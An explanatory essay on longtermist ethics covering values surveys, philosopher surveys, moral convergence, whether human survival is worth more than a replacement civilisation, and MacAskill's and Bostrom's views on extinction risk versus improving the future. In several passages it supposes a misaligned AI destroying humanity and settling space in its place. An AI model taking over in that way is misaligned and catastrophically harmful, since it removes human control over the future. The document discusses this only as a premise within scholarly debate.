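Newer data may show whether countries are still moving apart. The World Values Survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis has published results for Greece from 2025 and plans to compare them with other countries' as those come out. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that the study's new wave began in December 2025.

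### People who reflect for a living

National averages depend heavily on upbringing, religion and politics, so professional philosophers might be a better guide to how careful thought affects people's values. In 2020, the PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 philosophers to give their views, and 1,785 completed it. More than half of these worked in the United States. The table shows some answers from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The percentages include people who only leaned toward an answer, and people could choose more than one.

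| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18% |
| May people eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only products such as milk 26%, neither 18% |
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology (based on duties) 32%, consequentialism (based on outcomes) 31% |
| What makes a life go well? | A list of objective goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, experience alone 13% |
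| Would a person survive having their brain replaced by a digital copy? | No 54%, yes 27% |

Philosophers agree much more about abortion and capital punishment than about moral theory. This could mean that different theories lead to the same practical conclusions, but it could also reflect a shared political outlook, as 53% favoured socialism and only 30% capitalism. Philosophers are also divided about eating animals, which is a practical question too.

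Two philosophers are unlikely to agree on several theoretical questions at once. Among people who chose a single answer, two randomly selected philosophers would have about a 15% chance of accepting the same moral theory and a 28% chance of accepting the same theory of wellbeing. If the two questions were independent, the chance of agreeing on both would be about 4%. Even if they agreed on both and accepted an objective list theory of wellbeing, they might disagree about which goods belong on the list.

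Philosophers' views also change slowly. Among people who answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, the balance of opinion on most questions shifted by less than two percentage points, though some individual changes may have cancelled out. In one of the larger shifts, support for consequentialism fell by about four points and support for virtue ethics rose by about the same amount.

Studying ethics may have some effect on moral attitudes. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields, and found that the ethicists had somewhat stricter moral attitudes on some issues. But people with strict attitudes may also be more likely to become ethicists.

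These results count against the idea that a few decades of careful thought are enough to produce agreement, even among people with similar training who read many of the same arguments. They are weaker evidence about ideal reflection, because philosophers may disagree for reasons that better conditions would remove. In a paper described in LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), Lewis Ross notes that philosophers are reluctant to defer to one another's published work. So a good argument has to persuade each of them separately, whereas most scientists accept results they haven't checked. The questions may also be too hard for human minds.

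### Why some values have spread

Some values have spread widely. Forethought points out that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago. It offers three explanations for past moral convergence, none of which gives a reason to expect moral progress to continue.

Liberal values may have spread through a historical accident. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be more authoritarian. The growing gap in values between Western countries and the rest fits the idea that liberal values owe much to Western history. But nobody can rerun history to see which other values might have spread.

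Another explanation is that industrial and post-industrial economies favour liberal and egalitarian values, perhaps because societies with those values grow faster. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar incomes have tended to hold similar values throughout the past 40 years. But income can't be the whole explanation, because average income in both Hong Kong and Canada rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 between 2000 and 2020 while their views on homosexuality moved apart. If economic needs explain much of the trend towards liberal and egalitarian values, it might end once AI does most of the work and human labour has little economic value.

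People may also have conformed to avoid conflict and make trade easier. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so outside pressure can eventually change what people believe as well as what they do. The convergence within the European Union fits this explanation, though it could also come from trade and travel. But some people become more attached to their own culture when they encounter others.

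The three explanations together fit the surveys better than any one alone. Wealth seems to change family life in similar ways almost everywhere, close ties may make neighbours more alike, and local history affects what people do with their wealth.

The prospects for convergence would be better if education and argument had made people wiser. This is hard to test because education usually rises along with income. Talhelm suggests using natural experiments, such as Norway's extension of compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Children born just before and just after the cutoff grew up in the same economy but spent different amounts of time at school. Even then, a change in their values could come from their teachers' beliefs rather than better reasoning.

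### Judging the past by present values

The World Values Survey describes the shift toward secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression", but someone with traditional values could accept the same data and call the shift a moral decline.

People judge past changes in values by standards that those changes helped shape, so even random drift could look like progress. Under random drift, values from the distant past would usually differ more from people's own than values from the recent past, so each generation would see history as gradually moving toward its own views. Changes for the worse are also easy to overlook. Forethought notes that pointing them out can be taboo, because it often means defending a view that most people now reject.

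Few people consider smaller families a moral failure, for example, but total utilitarians might see an enormous loss of happy lives. Forethought estimates that the United States would have more than a billion people today if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people would not count their absence as a loss.

Factory farming is a clearer case of decline for anyone who gives much weight to animal suffering. It did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. The two examples can also conflict. If there were a billion Americans and each ate as much meat as Americans do now, many more animals would suffer, so someone who cares about both people and animals might be glad that families became smaller.

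### Progress for those who can't demand it

Even if the world has made real moral progress, the methods that produced it may not solve the problems that remain. Women, enslaved people and workers helped win their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do any of these things, and people kill about 200 million of them every day.

People who might never exist can't complain about being left out either. Forethought adds that people could design digital minds that enjoy serving them and never object, even if keeping such servants were wrong.

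People can campaign for those who can't speak for themselves, as animal welfare activists do. More than 40% of the philosophers surveyed favoured vegetarianism or veganism, so people can come to oppose a practice without being its victims. But these advocates have less to gain from winning than the victims do, and they have to work out what the victims need without being able to ask them. Advocates for possible future people also have to settle whether creating someone can be good for that person.

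### From surveys to long reflection

The World Values Survey measures what people think while living ordinary lives, under pressure from families, governments and neighbours. It doesn't directly measure what they would think after long reflection. Countries' values could diverge for decades because their circumstances differ, even if good arguments would eventually bring them together. Their values could also become more alike because they trade and watch the same films, then diverge once each person had the time and means to pursue their own ideals.

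Surveys also mostly cover questions that people already face. Forethought imagines two moral views as ranked lists of improvements to the world. Both lists might begin with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, then differ completely further down. Agreement about divorce or democracy is weak evidence of agreement on those later items, such as which kinds of minds to create. On a fussy view, most of the future's value could depend on the later items.

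The growing gaps between countries should therefore change a person's expectations only slightly. If someone gives a 60% probability to convergence after long reflection, and thinks the survey results are 1.2 times as likely if people would not converge, their probability should fall to about 56%. It should fall to about 43% if they think the results are twice as likely without convergence, but survey answers seem unlikely to be such a strong guide to the results of reflection.

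A more informative study would follow the same people, drawn from very different cultures, for many years. They would have time to consider one another's best arguments and nothing to gain by agreeing. Even this study would test only human reflection over a single lifetime.

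## What would happen without humanity, and whether survival could do harm

The worth of human survival is the value of the future with humanity minus the value of the future without it. On the usual scale, the value without humanity is zero, because extinction is defined as an outcome with no morally valuable successor. But if humanity died out, another species, aliens or AI systems might settle the galaxies that humanity would have settled. The value with humanity could also be negative, and survival would then do harm unless the alternative were even worse.

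### Who might take humanity's place

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe three possible replacements for humanity. Another species could develop technology during the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will remain habitable. Aliens could settle regions of space that humans would otherwise have reached. An AI system that had destroyed humanity could settle space itself.

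The chance that something would replace humanity depends on what causes the extinction. An AI that had taken control would already be there to replace us. An engineered pandemic would probably spare most other animals, because pathogens do not spread easily between distantly related species, but any replacement from Earth would still have to evolve. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics make up a fifth of the total risk this century.

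In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen found it reasonably plausible that, without humanity, evolution would not again produce a culture that accumulates technology over generations, as only humans and their close relatives have done on Earth. He relied on arguments by the philosopher Russell Powell.

The apparent absence of aliens gives this doubt some support. Mogensen notes that the observable universe contains roughly 10^20 Earth-like planets, most of them older than Earth, and that we have found no evidence of life on any of them. Perhaps complex, intelligent animals are fairly common but technological cultures are extremely rare. In that case, neither aliens nor a later species on Earth would be likely to replace humanity. But the step that rarely happens could also be an earlier one, such as the origin of life. Earth has already passed that step, so we could then infer little from the absence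 of aliens about whether crows or apes could one day build spacecraft.

Biologists disagree about how likely human-like intelligence is to evolve again. According to Big Think, Simon Conway Morris thinks it might well do so, since crows use tools, dolphins solve problems and octopuses escape from enclosures. But none of these animals has built a civilisation. *A Lonely Universe*, an essay in *Inference Review*, observes that more recent evolutionary transitions tend to be less common. Sexual reproduction arose in our lineage about a billion years ago, and human-like intelligence is much newer. Ord, whom Big Think also quotes, thinks re-evolution is "a much smaller chance than people imagine".

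In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill gave a 1–5% chance that humanity passes a point of no return this century, after which humans and most other mammals are gone and no technological species ever evolves again. Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%, partly because he counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied that such systems probably wouldn't matter morally, in which case a future with only them could be no better than one with no intelligent life.

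### What a replacement would be worth

Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that what people would value after reflection depends partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain. If so, a future shaped by humanity's descendants would fit those values better than one shaped by anyone else. Several readers of a draft disagreed because they expected their own values after reflection not to depend on being human.

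If those readers are right and other minds reflect too, a later species or an alien civilisation might use the galaxies nearly as well as humans would. Broad convergence therefore makes the human future more valuable but also makes humanity easier to replace.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that if humanity dies out, there is a 50% chance that another civilisation takes its place. Under broad convergence, the replacement achieves 0.24, a little less than humanity's 0.3, because it starts later and can reach fewer galaxies. In the other two cases it achieves only 0.0005. Humanity's figures for all three cases are those assumed earlier.

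| Case | Value with humanity | Value of a replacement | Expected value without humanity | Worth of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No convergence | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |
| Humans only | 0.3 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.29975 |
| Broad convergence | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

With Cotton-Barratt's credences of 40%, 15% and 45%, survival is worth about 0.13 on average, compared with 0.18 if nothing could replace humanity. Nearly all of the difference comes from the broad case. If the chance of replacement were 90%, the average would fall to about 0.08, and more than half of that would come from the humans-only case, even though that case has a credence of only 15%.

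Values can be idiosyncratic to one person or to humanity as a whole, and the two have opposite effects on how much human survival matters. If humans share values that no other mind would reach, survival is worth the most, because no one else would pursue those values. But someone whose values not even other humans would come to share loses little if aliens take humanity's place, since neither group would produce much that this person cares about.

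A takeover by AI differs from a pandemic because the AI would almost certainly take humanity's place. If the AI achieved 0.24 in the broad case, preventing the takeover would be worth only 0.06, a third of the figure in the table. Assuming 0.24 is generous to the AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would prefer space settlement inspired by human values to settlement by an AI with arbitrary values. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, Yudkowsky also expects most AI designs to lead to a universe with much less of what he values.

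### Agreement and disagreement can both go badly

The examples so far rest on the assumption that a future with humanity is better than nothing. Convergence does not guarantee this, since cultural evolution or a shared mistake in reasoning could lead everyone to a bad society.

Agreement on bad values can be worse than disagreement because it leaves nobody to resist them. If everyone thinks digital minds are mere tools, for example, nobody will campaign for them or pay others to treat them well. Suppose ordinary uses of resources do slight harm, so that *e* in the share model is −0.01, and a minority spends 2% of all resources on the best uses. *F* is then about 0.01. If the minority comes to share the majority's values, *F* falls to −0.01, and the future becomes worse than extinction.

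Lasting disagreement has dangers besides threats. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a society in which 5% of people want some powerless group to suffer and 95% want the opposite. Usually, fewer than 5% will act on the wish, because the majority will pass laws against it. But if groups with different values settle separate regions of space and no law covers them all, the cruel minority could inflict suffering in its own region. An agreement to forbid cruelty could therefore prevent a great deal of harm, even if the groups agreed on little else.

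### The case that survival is good in expectation

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future people's values are much more likely to match what we would want after reflection, or to be unrelated to it, than to be its opposite. They expect future people who care about reflection to be better at it than we are, because they will probably be more intelligent, know more and have more time. Technology might also let them experience what another creature feels.

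If people reach different values from ours after reflection, or don't reflect at all, their values will probably not be the opposite of ours. There are countless things to want, and few of them are exactly what we most want to avoid. An AI that wants only paperclips, for example, has no objection to happiness itself.

For this reason, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people to spend far more on creating happy minds than miserable ones. In one rough calculation, they guess a ratio of 40 to 1. Deliberate spending could matter more than side effects, because a mind designed to be happy might produce much more happiness from the same resources than a mind designed for work. The expected value could then be positive even if most futures were mediocre, because the good futures would be good enough to outweigh the bad ones.

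What the ratio implies depends on how bad suffering is. At 40 to 1, deliberate spending does more good than harm unless a unit spent on suffering does more than 40 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that people who give suffering that much priority may see space settlement as bad.

Indifference is a bigger problem for their argument than malice. Factory farmers confine animals to produce cheap meat, and the suffering is a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a future in which today's mixture of humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreads through space. Total welfare in that future is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A creature with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth of a human under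 the first method but a thousandth under the second, so under the second the suffering of vast numbers of small wild animals can outweigh human happiness.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think there is fairly little value in humanity surviving so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space, because descendants who would stay home for moral reasons would probably have settled it in a decent way anyway. In their illustration, good descendants avoid a loss of 10 by staying home, while indifferent ones settle space and cause a loss of 100.

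### The case that it is not highly positive

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) scores arguments on both sides and reaches a gloomier conclusion. Anthis combines these scores and other people's estimates in different ways. The expected value of human expansion is weakly negative in about 40% of these combinations, highly negative in 30% and weakly positive in 30%, and it is hardly ever highly positive. These percentages show how the result varies with the method, not how likely good and bad futures are. Anthis advises readers to be very skeptical of all such estimates.

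Anthis pays particular attention to minds that can suffer but can't protect themselves. The future could contain enormous numbers of small, strange minds with no political power, and people might create them for labour, scientific experiments, war games or revenge. Cooperation may not help these minds, since they would have nothing to offer in return. Anthis also suggests that suffering may be simpler to produce than happiness, much as there are more ways for a machine to fail than to work.

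Anthis takes only limited comfort from moral convergence. Most human value systems treat suffering as bad, which might suggest that there are moral facts for future people to discover. But Anthis considers such facts unlikely or even impossible, and adds that people who discovered them might not care.

The main reply is that people want good things more often than bad ones, and technology gives them more power to get what they want. Anthis answers that animal suffering can support either side. If the suffering on farms and in the wild is unintended, good intentions have not prevented two of the largest harms in the world. If people could end the suffering and choose not to, their intentions are less good than they seem.

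Still, kindness could come to require less sacrifice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people could avoid most of the suffering of digital workers while keeping most of their productivity, so even a little concern could be enough to prevent much of it. They acknowledge that slight concern might not be enough if suffering made minds much better at their tasks. Nobody yet knows how to build a digital mind that feels anything, so there is little evidence about what people would have to give up to treat one well.

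### Why pessimists should think about replacements

Someone who expects a bad human future might still prefer it to whatever would follow extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz express this with a formula. Let *V* be the amount of good in the human future and *D* the amount of bad, so that its value is *V* − *D*. A replacement appears with probability *p*. Its ratio of good to bad is *r* times humanity's, and its total amount of good and bad together is *a* times humanity's, where *r* and *a* lie between 0 and 1. The expected value without humanity is then

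*p* × *a*(*V* + *D*) × (*rV*/*D* − 1) / (*rV*/*D* + 1).

The table applies the formula to three people who all set *p*, *a* and *r* to 0.5 but disagree about humanity.

| Person | Good (*V*) | Bad (*D*) | Value with humanity | Value without humanity | Worth of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.83 | 5.17 |
| Mild pessimist | 4.9 | 5.1 | −0.2 | −0.88 | 0.68 |
| Strong pessimist | 2 | 8 | −6 | −1.94 | −4.06 |

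The mild pessimist expects humanity to do more harm than good but should still favour survival, because a replacement would probably be worse. The strong pessimist still considers survival bad, but much less so once replacements are taken into account. The optimist's estimate changes least. Someone who thought the optimist and the strong pessimist equally likely to be right would value survival at 0 if they ignored replacements and at about 0.56 if they considered them.

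This result depends on the assumption that other civilisations would be worse than humanity. Under broad convergence, *r* might be close to 1. If it were exactly 1, survival would be worth −0.15 to the mild pessimist, who would no longer have a reason to favour it.

Humanity might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a 20% chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about after reflection. If it is, they suppose altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad, so in expectation about 5% of deliberate moral spending would reduce existing suffering. Another 2.5% would create new suffering. On these numbers, someone who cares only about suffering could see humanity's survival as good. But they call the numbers wild guesses and the result an upper bound, and the calculation leaves out any new suffering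 created as a side effect.

Even negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, does not straightforwardly favour human extinction. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian should welcome a weapon that painlessly killed every human. Mogensen points out that other animals would go on suffering, so the view favours the extinction of all creatures with welfare but may not favour the extinction of humanity alone. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Mogensen treated arguments that extinction would be desirable as serious challenges but concluded that people should remain committed to humanity's survival.

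### When a chance of one in 10^22 is enough

If there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad, survival can be harmful in expectation even if it almost always leads to something wonderful. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that badness has no limit, because making a hell much larger could always make it twice as bad. Suppose there will be a hell in the solar system unless someone uses a technology that will either prevent it or make it ten times as large. If badness is proportional to size, they should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%.

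Now suppose that a utopia around one star is worth almost 1, the most that any future can be worth, and that a hell around one star is worth −1. Filling all 10^22 reachable star systems with utopias would still be worth only about 1, but filling them with hells would be worth −10^22. If the chance of the universal hell is *q* and every other future is as good as possible, the expected value of survival is

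(1 − *q*) − 10^22 × *q*.

This is negative if *q* is greater than about one in 10^22, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 73 times in a row. Nobody could be confident that the risk is so small. On this view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. *Beyond Existential Risk* does not recommend promoting extinction, but presents this as a problem for anyone who uses a limit on value to defend focusing only on preventing existential catastrophe.

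The calculation also assumes that the future without humanity is worth exactly zero. If aliens or AI systems could create the same hell, survival would be harmful only if it raised the overall chance of that hell by more than about one in 10^22. For example, if a replacement has a 50% chance of appearing and would be twice as likely as humanity to create the hell, survival doesn't change the risk, so it is good. Nobody can compare such tiny probabilities, so the view may give no usable answer about whether survival is good.

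A limit on how bad a future can be would remove the problem. If no future could be worse than −10, the chance of the worst future would have to exceed one in 11 before survival became harmful. But someone who accepted such a limit would hardly care whether an already enormous hell became ten times larger.

Another approach is to limit how strongly a person's preferences respond to value, instead of limiting value itself. Mogensen explains that the standard axioms of rational choice, once extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, require such a limit in both directions. One natural version is an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the world as a whole is neither good nor bad. A person with these preferences would be cautious about gambling on human survival if they thought the universe was already very good, and might welcome the gamble if they thought the universe was already terrible.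 Their attitude to humanity's future could therefore depend on the welfare of distant aliens.

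## Preventing extinction or improving the futures in which humanity survives

The expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*, so people can raise it by making catastrophe less likely (raising *S*) or by improving the futures in which humanity survives (raising *F*). Convergence affects this choice because it could make *F* high without anyone working to raise it.

### How much there is to gain

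With MacAskill's figures of 0.8 for *S* and 0.1 for *F*, ending all risk of catastrophe would raise the expected value from 0.08 to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every future in which humanity survives as good as a best feasible one would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. MacAskill points out that raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as ending the risk.

The comparison changes quickly as *F* rises. In the table, *S* is 0.8 throughout.

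| *F* | Gain from ending all risk | Gain from perfecting the surviving futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

The two gains are equal when *F* equals *S*. Someone who expects nearly everyone to converge on the right values and act on them might put *F* at 0.9, and ending the risk of extinction would then gain more. But someone can expect convergence under good conditions and still put *F* far lower, because people may make permanent decisions before they have had time to reflect.

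MacAskill also gives more extreme examples. If *S* is 0.95 and *F* is 0.05, the ratio is 361, and if *S* is 0.99 and *F* is 0.01, it is 9,801. He suggests that the expected ratio may therefore be higher than a person's middle estimate. But averaging ratios exaggerates this effect. Someone who considered MacAskill's three pairs of figures equally likely would get an average ratio of about 3,400, even though the average gain from perfecting the surviving futures would be only about 115 times the average gain from ending the risk.

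MacAskill also argues, crediting Philip Trammell, that a world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average even if it survives. Suppose that half of all possible worlds are careful and certain to survive, with an *F* of 0.13, while the other half are careless, with a 60% chance of survival and an *F* of 0.05. Overall, *S* is still 0.8 and *F* is still 0.1. But all the catastrophes happen in careless worlds, so preventing them adds only 0.01, half the earlier figure.

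### Tractability and neglectedness

People choosing what to work on need to know how much of each problem they could solve, since nobody can solve either completely. On MacAskill's figures, a project that removed a thousandth of the risk of catastrophe would add 0.00002 to the expected value. A project to improve the futures in which humanity survives would add as much by closing 1/36,000 of the gap between an *F* of 0.1 and an *F* of 1. However, it may be much harder to know how to close any of that gap than how to reduce the risk.

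MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view. Because of it, he concludes only that preventing extinction and improving the futures in which humanity survives are "in the same ballpark" of priority, not that the second has higher priority.

How much an extra person can do also depends on how many people are already working on a problem. If progress rises with the logarithm of effort, a problem that gets 100 times as much effort as another offers a hundredth as much progress for each extra hour. In Tremlett's symposium, OscarD suggested preventing extinction has broad support, which makes the work easier but also less neglected. MacAskill agreed, and thought neglectedness matters more than the broad support.

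He based this on what Americans would pay for safety. The US government values a life at about $10 million when it weighs the costs of protecting people. By that standard, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill doesn't expect them to spend this much, but he expects them to spend more as the risks become clearer. Very few people have any comparable interest in how others will use distant galaxies.

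Two other participants, Christopher Clay and Toby Tremlett, doubted that the $10 million figure shows what the public wants. Officials use it to choose between small safety measures, and Tremlett noted that the government would spend far more to rescue a few hostages.

MacAskill is optimistic about tractability mainly because of what happened with AI takeover and engineered pathogens. A decade earlier, he was very sceptical that anyone could do much about either, and almost no organisations worked on them. By 2025, dozens did. This growth is encouraging, but people are more likely to remember fields that grew than fields that didn't, and a field can grow without solving its problem.

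Tyler John described attempts to change the long-run future as, roughly, long-term power grabs by people with certain values. Powerful people already compete for influence, which makes such work less neglected than it looks. But few of them care about influence over the distant future, so John suggested looking for changes that would redistribute power only much later.

Greg Colbourn objected that there may be no time for any of this. He put the chance that misaligned superintelligent AI wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% unless governments enforce a global ban on developing it. John replied with a simple model in which the chance of extinction is 90% and the best futures are 1,000 times as good as the future that survivors would get by default. He concluded that preventing extinction should come first only if it is at least ten times as tractable. His assumptions imply a threshold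 of about 111 times, because with an *S* of 0.1 and an *F* of 0.001, perfecting the surviving futures adds about 111 times as much value as ending the risk.

Colbourn thought that preventing extinction could well be that much more tractable, because nobody has shown that a superintelligent AI can be aligned even in theory, and the best futures require alignment. He also asked why preventing extinction now would mean losing the better futures forever. If people could survive first and improve the future later, the low default value in John's model would be too pessimistic.

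Whether people converge affects how tractable it is to improve the surviving futures, as well as how much value that would add. If nobody converges and *F* is 0.001, perfecting those futures would add almost 4,000 times as much value as ending the risk of extinction. But perfecting them by the standards of a person with idiosyncratic values would require everyone else to serve those values, and other people have no reason to do that. If people would converge given enough time, ensuring that they have that time might be sufficient.

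MacAskill calls the aim of this second kind of work "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself toward near-best futures. He thinks it plausibly includes very low existential risk, many moral views that can flourish side by side, and careful decision-making. People can work toward it without knowing what the best future is like.

### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom wrote in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that utilitarians who maximise expected total welfare should make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

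MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Bostrom's rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They think it depends on a claim they call Dichotomy, that possible futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other extremely good, with hardly any in between. If Dichotomy were true, no action could move the future out of these clusters, and the most anyone could do would be to make the good one more likely, as the rule recommends.

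The two-cluster claim is compatible with a low *F*. If one surviving future in ten is as good as possible and the other nine are worthless, every future belongs to one of the clusters, but *F* is only 0.1. If an early mistake had permanently ruined the nine bad futures, Bostrom would count them as existential catastrophes, and helping people avoid the mistake would follow his rule. Some of what MacAskill calls improving the surviving futures would therefore count as reducing existential risk.

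The main disagreement is about how likely futures of intermediate value are. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers three reasons to expect few of them: good enough civilisations may all move toward the best form, value may have a low upper limit, or the best uses of resources may be vastly better than the rest. It finds none of these reasons convincing enough to support the rule.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

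MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P*₁ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if someone takes the action, and *K*₁ the expected value of the future if they take it and there is no catastrophe. Let *P*₀ and *K*₀ be the same quantities if they waste their time or money instead. The action then increases expected value by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

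The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

Preventing extinction can conflict with improving the futures in which humanity survives. In an example from the paper, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

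If the value of the future without the government is 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so forming the government makes things worse, although it would be the right choice under Bostrom's rule. Forming it would be worthwhile only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

The 5% figure depends partly on what people expect from reflection. Someone who thinks good values would win out even under an authoritarian government might consider the loss smaller, while someone who thinks people converge only if they can argue freely might consider it much larger.

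The formula also shows that each kind of work can make the other more valuable. Starting from an *S* of 0.8 and an *F* of 0.1, ending all risk adds 0.02 and perfecting the surviving futures adds 0.72, but doing both adds 0.92. That is 0.18 more than the sum of the separate gains, because survival is worth more when the future is better. Under the formula, this extra counts as trajectory impact, though neither project could produce it alone.

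### Divided resources and uncertainty

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives two general arguments that futures of intermediate value are common. One is that groups with different values may divide the available resources. In the share model, if everyone else's projects are worthless, moving one percentage point of all resources to people who hold the evaluating view raises *F* by 0.01, which improves the future without preventing a catastrophe.

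This argument is weaker if people divide space among a vast number of independent groups. Good and bad regions might then average out, so most futures in which humanity survives would have about the same value, and the main task would be to survive until the division. But a decision that affected many groups at once, such as a rule about who may own a galaxy, could still shift the average.

The other argument is that nobody knows whether futures form two clusters, and this uncertainty alone makes intermediate values fairly likely. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the two-cluster claim, under which the future's value is either 0 or 1, and a 50% chance to values being spread evenly between 0 and 1. They should then give a 40% chance to a value between 0.1 and 0.9.

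A defender of Bostrom's rule could answer that more is at stake if the two-cluster claim is true than if it is false. For example, if civilisations don't tend toward the best form, perhaps there are no moral facts, and perhaps it then matters much less what anyone does with the galaxies. The possibility of two clusters would then outweigh the alternatives in the decision, even if it were fairly unlikely.

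MacAskill and Assadi reply that even if there were moral facts, people might not act on them, so the two questions are less closely connected than this argument requires. An antirealist can also deny that anything becomes less important without moral facts. Someone who cares about poor people may think they would deserve help whether or not moral facts exist. Giving extra weight to possibilities with more at stake also lets ever more extreme views determine the decision, as the stubbed-toe method does.

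Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that MacAskill and Assadi argued against a particularly strong form of the rule, so their argument needed a particularly strong form of the two-cluster claim. He thinks a rule of thumb can give better or worse advice than other rules people might follow but can't be false, and that one example where it fails does not show that another rule would do better.

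He finds a weaker version of the two-cluster claim more plausible. He suggests that most permanent changes that predictably make the future worse would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Such changes would themselves count as existential catastrophes, so Bostrom's rule already covers them. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

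If Cotton-Barratt is right, permanent losses of 5%, like the one in the world-government example, are unusual. Neither side has evidence about how common they would be. Bostrom's rule also has a practical advantage, because it is much easier for rival governments to agree not to destroy the world than to agree on which values should shape it.

### Acting as if values converge

Someone who expects little convergence might conclude that they should seek power for themselves, because if nobody else comes to share their values, the future will be good by their standards only to the extent that they control it. Forethought answers that people should act mostly on the assumption of broad convergence, even if they aren't sure of it, because their actions do more good if convergence happens.

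Forethought compares what one person could achieve in each case:

- **No convergence.** The person has a billionth of all power, and the future will be a hundred-millionth as good as if they had all of it. Over a lifetime, they increase their power a hundredfold. The future is then a millionth as good as it could be, so they have added about one part in a million.
- **Broad convergence.** *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1. The person adds as much by raising *S* by one part in 100,000, or slightly less by raising *F* by one part in a million. Forethought thinks a person who devotes their life to the problem can do better than this.

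The second estimate is ambitious. If people's efforts added up, 20,000 people who each raised *S* by one part in 100,000 would end all risk of catastrophe, and 900,000 people who each raised *F* by one part in a million would bring it from 0.1 to 1. Neither number is absurd, but Forethought gives no evidence for either.

Forethought grants that the result could change for someone able to multiply their power enormously. Someone who increased their power 100,000-fold instead of a hundredfold would add about one part in a thousand, far more than most people could hope to add in the other case. The argument is therefore least persuasive for the people best placed to seize power, though Forethought adds that there are plausibly other reasons not to seek it.

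The probability of each case matters too. Cotton-Barratt's credences of 40% for no convergence and 45% for broad convergence are so close that they barely affect the comparison. But someone who is 99% sure that values don't converge should multiply the benefit of seeking power by 0.99 and the benefit of the alternative by at most 0.01. The alternative would then be better only if it did about 100 times as much good with convergence as seeking power would do without it.

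Forethought's other reason, which it calls much more debatable, is that a person might care more about what happens if values converge, as MacAskill thinks he would. This would not persuade someone who expects to care just as much about distant galaxies whether or not they do.

Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He would heavily discount the no-convergence case when making decisions, because in that case the world would probably not end up close to his ideal even if people saved it. He adds that his own values tomorrow might lead somewhere quite different from his values today, so he sees little reason to prefer a world designed by his future self to one designed by another reasonable person.

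One objection is that saving the world could be valuable even without convergence, because people might get most of what they want through trade, or Cotton-Barratt and others like him might win control of most resources. A person with selfish or partial values might also have more in common with their future self than with strangers. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had not worked out the consequences properly because, in some sense, he doesn't really believe in the no-convergence case.

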